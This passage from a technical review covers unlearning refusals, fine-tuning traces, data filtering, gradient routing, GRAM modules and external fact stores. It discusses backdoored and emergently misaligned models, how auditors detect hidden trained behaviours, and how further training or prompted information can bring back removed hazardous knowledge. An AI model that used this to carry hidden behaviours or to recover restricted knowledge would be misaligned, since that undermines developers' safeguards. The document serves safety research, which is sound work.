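| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
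| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

Unlearning refusals in the safety category affected almost everything else, while unlearning them in the cybersecurity category had much narrower effects. General knowledge scores fell by at most about one percentage point. Ordinary training on answers that complied with the requests produced a similar spread, so the spread isn't specific to unlearning.

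The study measured only refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* defines emergent misalignment as a model starting to behave badly without a harmful request, so refusing less often is a different failure. A model could stop refusing some requests without tending to give malicious answers to ordinary questions.

Researchers have found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. Such a shared signal could explain why unlearning affects refusal across many topics, but unevenly. As a made-up example, suppose a model refuses when the signal exceeds 5, and that toxic requests raise it to 9, biased ones to 7 and cybersecurity requests to 6. If unlearning lowers the signal by 3 for all requests, the model still refuses toxic requests but accepts the other two.

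The cybersecurity results don't fit a general weakening of the signal, though. Mistral rarely refused requests about privacy and sensitive content to begin with, so a weaker signal should have easily reduced those refusals, but they hardly changed. Unlearning may instead have weakened the connection between cybersecurity and the signal.

Mushtaq and colleagues attribute the spread to overlap between the categories. They derived a direction for each of the two unlearned categories from the original model's activations in an early layer, and compared it with activations for the other categories. In Mistral, the safety direction overlapped with all of them, while the cybersecurity direction mainly overlapped with safety. This matches the pattern of the spread, but two unlearned categories are very few to base a correlation on. The safety category is also vague, and they assembled it from several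 general collections, so some of its requests may closely resemble those in other categories. In Qwen, the safety experiment trained more of the model than the cybersecurity experiment did, which could have added to the difference in spread.

Adding example refusals from the affected categories to the retain set reversed part of the damage. In Mistral, refusals of cybersecurity requests recovered to 69.5%, slightly above the original rate, while safety refusals stayed low at 40.9%. Refusals of biased requests recovered only to 56.5%. A model can therefore learn to treat subjects differently even if their refusals normally share a signal, but current training separates the subjects only partly.

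### New uses for old neurons

If *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a chosen dataset, changes how a model uses existing knowledge, the same neurons should have similar roles before and afterwards. Shone and Dunlap tested this by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their fine-tuned models included examples of emergent misalignment, hidden backdoors and *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

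The comparison also helped to find the neurons behind a trained behaviour and helped an auditor discover behaviours that the training had hidden. Adding a neuron's output vector to the stream could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. This is good evidence that existing neurons can control a disposition, but not that a disposition normally depends on just one neuron.

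The changes are also visible without looking at individual neurons. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 narrowly trained models with one to 32 billion weights. The researchers ran each model and its original on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference between their activations at a middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h_j^{\text{trained}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big),$$

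where $j$ is the position in the text. Since the texts had nothing to do with the training, one might expect this average to be meaningless. But it pointed towards words from the training subject. When the researchers added it to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling risk and doubling returns.

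An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only talk to the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The researchers think the differences are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns finance, a model can lower its loss by always favouring finance, and nothing in the training penalises it for doing so on other subjects. Removing this constant shift made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly prevented the shift, but sometimes made the intended behaviour harder to learn.

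Twenty of the 33 models had learned sets of false facts, such as incorrect advice about baking cakes, and they showed the same kind of trace, which complicates the comparison between facts and dispositions. A simple shared signal may therefore come partly from narrow training itself. Models that acquire their dispositions from the varied data used in ordinary post-training might have a more complicated signal, or none.

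### Separate objectives for knowledge and toxicity

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that unlearning dangerous knowledge and unlearning toxic language need different training objectives. They first tried much the same objective for both, a version of RMU, but it reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activations at different layers, and used the direction $p_i$ that each classifier found at layer $i$. If $h_i$ is the stream there at the last token of a toxic text, their new objective lowers

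$$\sum_i (h_i \cdot p_i)^2 ,$$

which is zero when the stream is at right angles to the toxic direction at every chosen layer. This reduced toxicity by 6–24% across four models with seven or eight billion weights.

The toxic directions differed between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the directions in late layers were more alike. Each direction also had many small components rather than a few large ones. The researchers conclude that no single direction describes toxicity throughout the model, and that changing individual neurons is unlikely to remove it.

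That conclusion counts against a very simple account of dispositions, but the evidence has limits. Classifiers at two layers can find different directions even when the model represents toxicity the same way at both, because several directions may separate toxic from harmless text equally well. Recognising toxic text also isn't the same as tending to write it. A model needs to recognise toxicity to refuse it, and that ability may be more complicated than the signal that triggers the refusal.

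The results also give only modest support for using separate objectives. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and general ability into a score from 0 to 1. For toxicity, their method raised this score from 0.34 to 0.43 in Llama, but only by 0.02 or 0.03 in the other three models. Their separate method for dangerous knowledge scored best in three of the models but zero in Llama. The toxicity objective acted on nine layers, while RMU usually acts on one, so some of the improvement may come from changing more of the model.

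Other evidence for a difference comes from post-training. Atil and colleagues cite Du and colleagues, who found that post-training left factual storage largely unchanged but substantially changed the direction associated with refusal. Atil and colleagues also cite an earlier study of toxicity, in which preference training left the neurons that promote toxic text mostly intact but made many small changes elsewhere that steered the activations away from those neurons. Preference training therefore seems to have suppressed toxicity much as unlearning often suppresses facts.

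### A shared signal and the knowledge behind it

Facts and dispositions may differ most in how much separate information a model has to store. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, each person's university carried about 8.2 bits, so the universities of 1,000 people carried about 8,200 bits, and no general rule could replace them. A disposition to refuse 1,000 kinds of request needs only one output for all of them. In an associative memory, many keys would share the same value.

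Recognising those inputs may require a lot of knowledge, but the model already has it for other purposes. To flatter a novelist, for example, a model must know what novelists like to hear, and to flatter a chemist it must know some chemistry. A single signal could make the model use both kinds of knowledge to please the user. That signal might be simple even though the knowledge, like the facts Shone and Dunlap studied, depends on neurons throughout the model.

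A shared signal would explain why narrow training can have such broad effects. Training that changes the signal on one subject would change behaviour wherever the model uses that signal, while training against a single fact mainly affects facts entangled with it. Unlearning a disposition would also leave most of the knowledge behind it intact. For example, a model that no longer flatters novelists would still contain information about what they like to hear, and a small amount of further training might be enough to make it use that information again.

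## Training models so that knowledge sits in known places

Unlearning has to work with the arrangement of knowledge that ordinary training produced. Researchers have also tried to control that arrangement by deciding during training which weights can learn from which texts. In models of up to five billion weights, later deleting the weights assigned to a subject had nearly the same effect as never training on it. Transformers therefore don't have to spread every subject across all their weights, though this doesn't show where an ordinarily trained model stores its knowledge.

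### Leaving the texts out

The simplest way to control what a model stores is *data filtering*, which removes texts on a subject before training. A perfect filter would produce a model that had never been trained on the subject, so researchers usually judge other methods against filtering.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with texts related to biological threats and some without. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, while a milder version used a classifier to restore some harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers found no damage to unrelated abilities.

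When later trained on the missing subject, the filtered models substantially resisted learning it over as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so the result may not carry over to models with much more knowledge.

Filtering whole documents is crude. GPT-2's training text was in English, for example, but the model picked up some French from phrases quoted in it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving knowledge of biology. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and didn't train the model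 to predict it.

With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens of further training as a model unlearned with RMU to reach the unfiltered model's level on medical text. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different subjects and filters, and one measured answers to questions while the other measured predictions of text.

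A simple classifier could use the filtered models' activations to tell medical text from other text almost as well as it could with the unfiltered model's. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models were separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which takes little medical knowledge.

### Choosing which weights learn

In ordinary training, an error signal travels backwards from the output, and every weight that affected the prediction gets an update. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where this signal goes, without changing how the model makes its predictions. Suppose the output of component $v$ feeds into several later components $u$. The gradient at $v$ is normally a sum with one term for each $u$. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the training text $i$:

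$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha^{i}_{v,u}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If $\alpha$ is 0 for a connection, no error signal passes back along it, so text $i$ can't change the weights of $v$ through it.

To make knowledge removable, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. *Expand.* They add new neurons with random weights to certain layers.
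2. *Route.* They train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget set, they reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. *Ablate.* They delete the new neurons and train the model very briefly on the retain set to repair any damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model of 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The forget set was all the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing did better than every method they compared it with, including filtering. Filtering did worse because the unlabelled stories stayed in the training data and the model learned from them. With gradient routing, much of what the model learned from unlabelled stories seems to have ended up in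 the new neurons, an effect they call *absorption*.

Something similar happened in a model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next token was "California", the researchers let the error signal through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. But the names of American states probably have similar vectors in any language model, which could explain part of this result.

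### Why unlabelled texts settle in the same weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, studied absorption with a variant called *selective gradient masking*. They reserve some of the neurons and attention heads in every layer for the forget set. In their first experiment, these were 64 of the 2,048 neurons and one of the 32 heads. The label on each text determines which weights learn from it:

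| Text | While the model predicts | While the model learns | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "forget" | No change | Gradients of the general weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled "retain" | Reserved weights set to zero | No change | General only |
| Unlabelled | No change | No change | Both |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero for good.

The weight update rule suggests why unlabelled texts also change mostly the reserved weights. Each training step adds an outer product to a feed-forward output matrix, so a neuron's output vector changes in proportion to its activation. Suppose training on labelled Spanish stories has already made a reserved neuron activate on Spanish text. If an unlabelled Spanish story gives that neuron an activation of 3 and a general neuron an activation of 0.1, the reserved neuron's output vector changes 30 times as much.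 The reserved neuron then gets better at predicting Spanish, which leaves less error for the general neurons to correct.

Shilov and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Unlabelled texts from the forget set mainly updated the reserved weights, and texts from the retain set mainly updated the general ones. The researchers trained a model of 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and then tried to remove the Spanish. Filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories lacked labels, while masking lost effectiveness more slowly. Masking made the model worse at English than filtering did. Less Spanish leaked into the general weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but all these models are tiny.

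In a more realistic experiment, researchers tried to remove biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with labels from an ordinary classifier. They then measured how much further training on biology brought each model back to the level of an ordinary one. This took 13 million tokens after RMU and 92 million after masking. It took 85 million for a model trained without the biology articles, and 92 million for one trained without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. Masking required about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance, which is far less than distilling an unlearned model into a new network requires.

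### One model with sixteen combinations

Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of knowledge. A developer might want one version that knows virology for a vetted laboratory and another that doesn't for everyone else, and with filtering that would take two training runs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) get both versions from one run using GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method developed at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

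GRAM adds a group of extra neurons, called a *module*, to every feed-forward layer for each restricted subject. With four subjects, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = E_{\text{core}}(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j\, E_j(x),$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the ordinary feed-forward layer, $E_j$ is the module for subject $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Switching off a module just leaves some neurons out of the layer's sum.

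During training, virology text passes through the model's general weights and its virology module together. The module always learns from this text, but the general weights learn from only some of it, about half in the main experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen on restricted text. On general text, the general weights always learn. Occasionally a random module runs and learns too, so that general performance depends less on which modules are on.

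The researchers measured performance with a *compute ratio*. If $s(\ell)$ is the number of training steps an ordinary model takes to reach loss $\ell$ on some kind of text, the ratio is

$$\frac{s(\text{loss of the tested model})}{s(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}.$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that the tested model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training.

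They first used children's stories on 48 topics, with a module for each of four topics, in a model of 26 million weights. These are the compute ratios, averaged over different choices of which topic to keep:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
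| Filtering, then LoRA for each topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models reached 0.78 on topics they had never seen because most of what helps to predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories. GRAM came very close to 0.78. The unlearning method trains a model to give outputs closer to equal probabilities, and brief retraining brought that model almost back to the ordinary model's level.

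Better isolation came with slightly worse performance on the topics the model was supposed to keep, and both depended on how often the general weights learned from restricted text. The ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept ones when those weights never learned from it, and 0.89 and 1.04 when they always did.

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. GRAM again closely matched filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, but needed one training run instead of five. It also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, whereas retraining mostly reversed the unlearning. But the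 researchers retrained on only about half a million tokens from each subject, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect that retraining on substantially more data would partly restore the removed knowledge, even in filtered models.

Four modules, each on or off, give $2^4 = 16$ combinations. Roland and colleagues tested six of these: all modules off, each module on alone, and all four on. With all four on, the model predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, although it had never run that way in training. When they switched on four LoRA adapters at once, performance fell in every category. They didn't test the ten combinations with two or three modules on, but the result with all four makes a serious problem in those combinations less likely.

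Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on removed subjects. They point out that the larger models still predicted those subjects better than the smaller ones did. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and a change in the training procedure distorted GRAM's virology result at five billion weights when the module was on.

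Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. A model with five billion weights is small by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predict text, not what they can do in practice. They also don't know how GRAM would interact with post-training. If a developer trained the finished model to answer questions about viruses, some of that knowledge could end up in the general weights.

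### When labels are missing or wrong

All of these methods depend on identifying which texts concern the restricted subject. Shilov and colleagues report that one classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can compensate, but it also removes more text that the model should have learned from.

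GRAM works better than filtering or LoRA when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 400 million weights by removing the labels from half its training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM trained the whole model on it with every module switched on. After the researchers switched off all the modules, the compute ratio on restricted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for each of the other two. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

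This resembles the absorption that Cloud and colleagues described, though Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed the mechanism. The test was fairly easy, because whether a text had a label didn't depend on its content. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a news story that mentions a laboratory technique in passing. If the module never learned from the labelled examples to respond to text like that, the general weights would probably learn most of its content.

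### Facts outside the weights

A developer can also keep facts out of the weights. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models of 135 and 360 million weights to look facts up in an external store. When a model needs a fact, it produces a special marker. The system uses the model's last-layer activations at that point as a search query, finds the closest match in the store and inserts the matching text, and the model then continues writing.

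The training text has marks around each fact, added by other language models. If $M$ is the set of positions inside these marks, the main part of the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The sum skips the facts, so the model gets no direct reward for memorising them. A further term trains it to produce good search queries.

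The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries. Feldman and colleagues compared the larger model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on the same text, then switched off its access to the store. These are the scores on five tests of factual knowledge:

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
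| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA (difficult short questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (accuracy of written biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the store, but the weights still held some facts. Without the store, Co-LMLM kept more than half of the ordinary model's score on T-REx and wrote more accurate biographies than the ordinary model. Some of these answers may be guesses. The model also read the marked facts during training, though it didn't have to predict them, and could have learned something from how the text continued.

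To make the model forget something, an engineer deletes entries from the store. On TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model after deletion from one trained only on the retain set. General performance didn't fall, whereas it did with NPO, which changes the weights. Deleting a real fact would be harder, because the store contains an entry for every place where the training text states it, often in different words. Missing one entry could leave the answer available.

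### What this implies about ordinary models

Switching off a GRAM module removed most of the subject stored there without damaging everything else, and the measured loss in performance was small. This would not have happened if the design of transformers forced them to spread every subject across all their weights. Distributed storage in ordinary models must therefore come at least partly from how developers train them.

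Separating the knowledge may have done little harm because these models had spare capacity. In the 800-million-weight model, each module had about 49 million weights for 40 million tokens, or more than one weight per token, while the rest of the model had about one weight for every 20 tokens. Separating 1% of the training text this way is practical, but giving every subject its own module at the same ratio would take a far larger model.

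The separation is also coarse, because each module covers a whole subject and runs through every layer. Within the virology module, a fact about one virus could still depend on thousands of neurons that are also used for facts about other viruses. Roland and colleagues mention concurrent research that isolates large numbers of individual facts, but only at one model size.

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping subjects apart. In GRAM's experiments on children's stories, when the general weights were allowed to learn from every restricted story, switching off the modules left a compute ratio of 0.89 on the restricted topics, compared with 0.78 for filtered models. This suggests that some knowledge of those topics went into the general weights even though a module was available. An ordinary model has no such modules, so its knowledge of a topic could be spread evenly or concentrated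 in a few neurons that nobody chose. GRAM's results can't show which, because its training rules created the arrangement that makes deletion work.

### Facts a model can get without storing them

A model may still infer a missing fact from other facts it has learned, as it may after unlearning. This is especially likely when the restricted subject overlaps with one the model must retain, as virology does with medicine. Roland and colleagues accept that some subjects may be impossible to separate cleanly with any method.

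A prompt can also supply information that is missing from the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Safeguards that disrupt the model's activations on the subject helped, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with information in the prompt. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a restricted skill from a few examples in a prompt, or from the few texts that slip past a filter. Filtering has been more effective in larger models, but that trend could then reverse. Co-LMLM also depends on a model's ability to use supplied text to answer well, and someone else can add or remove that text.
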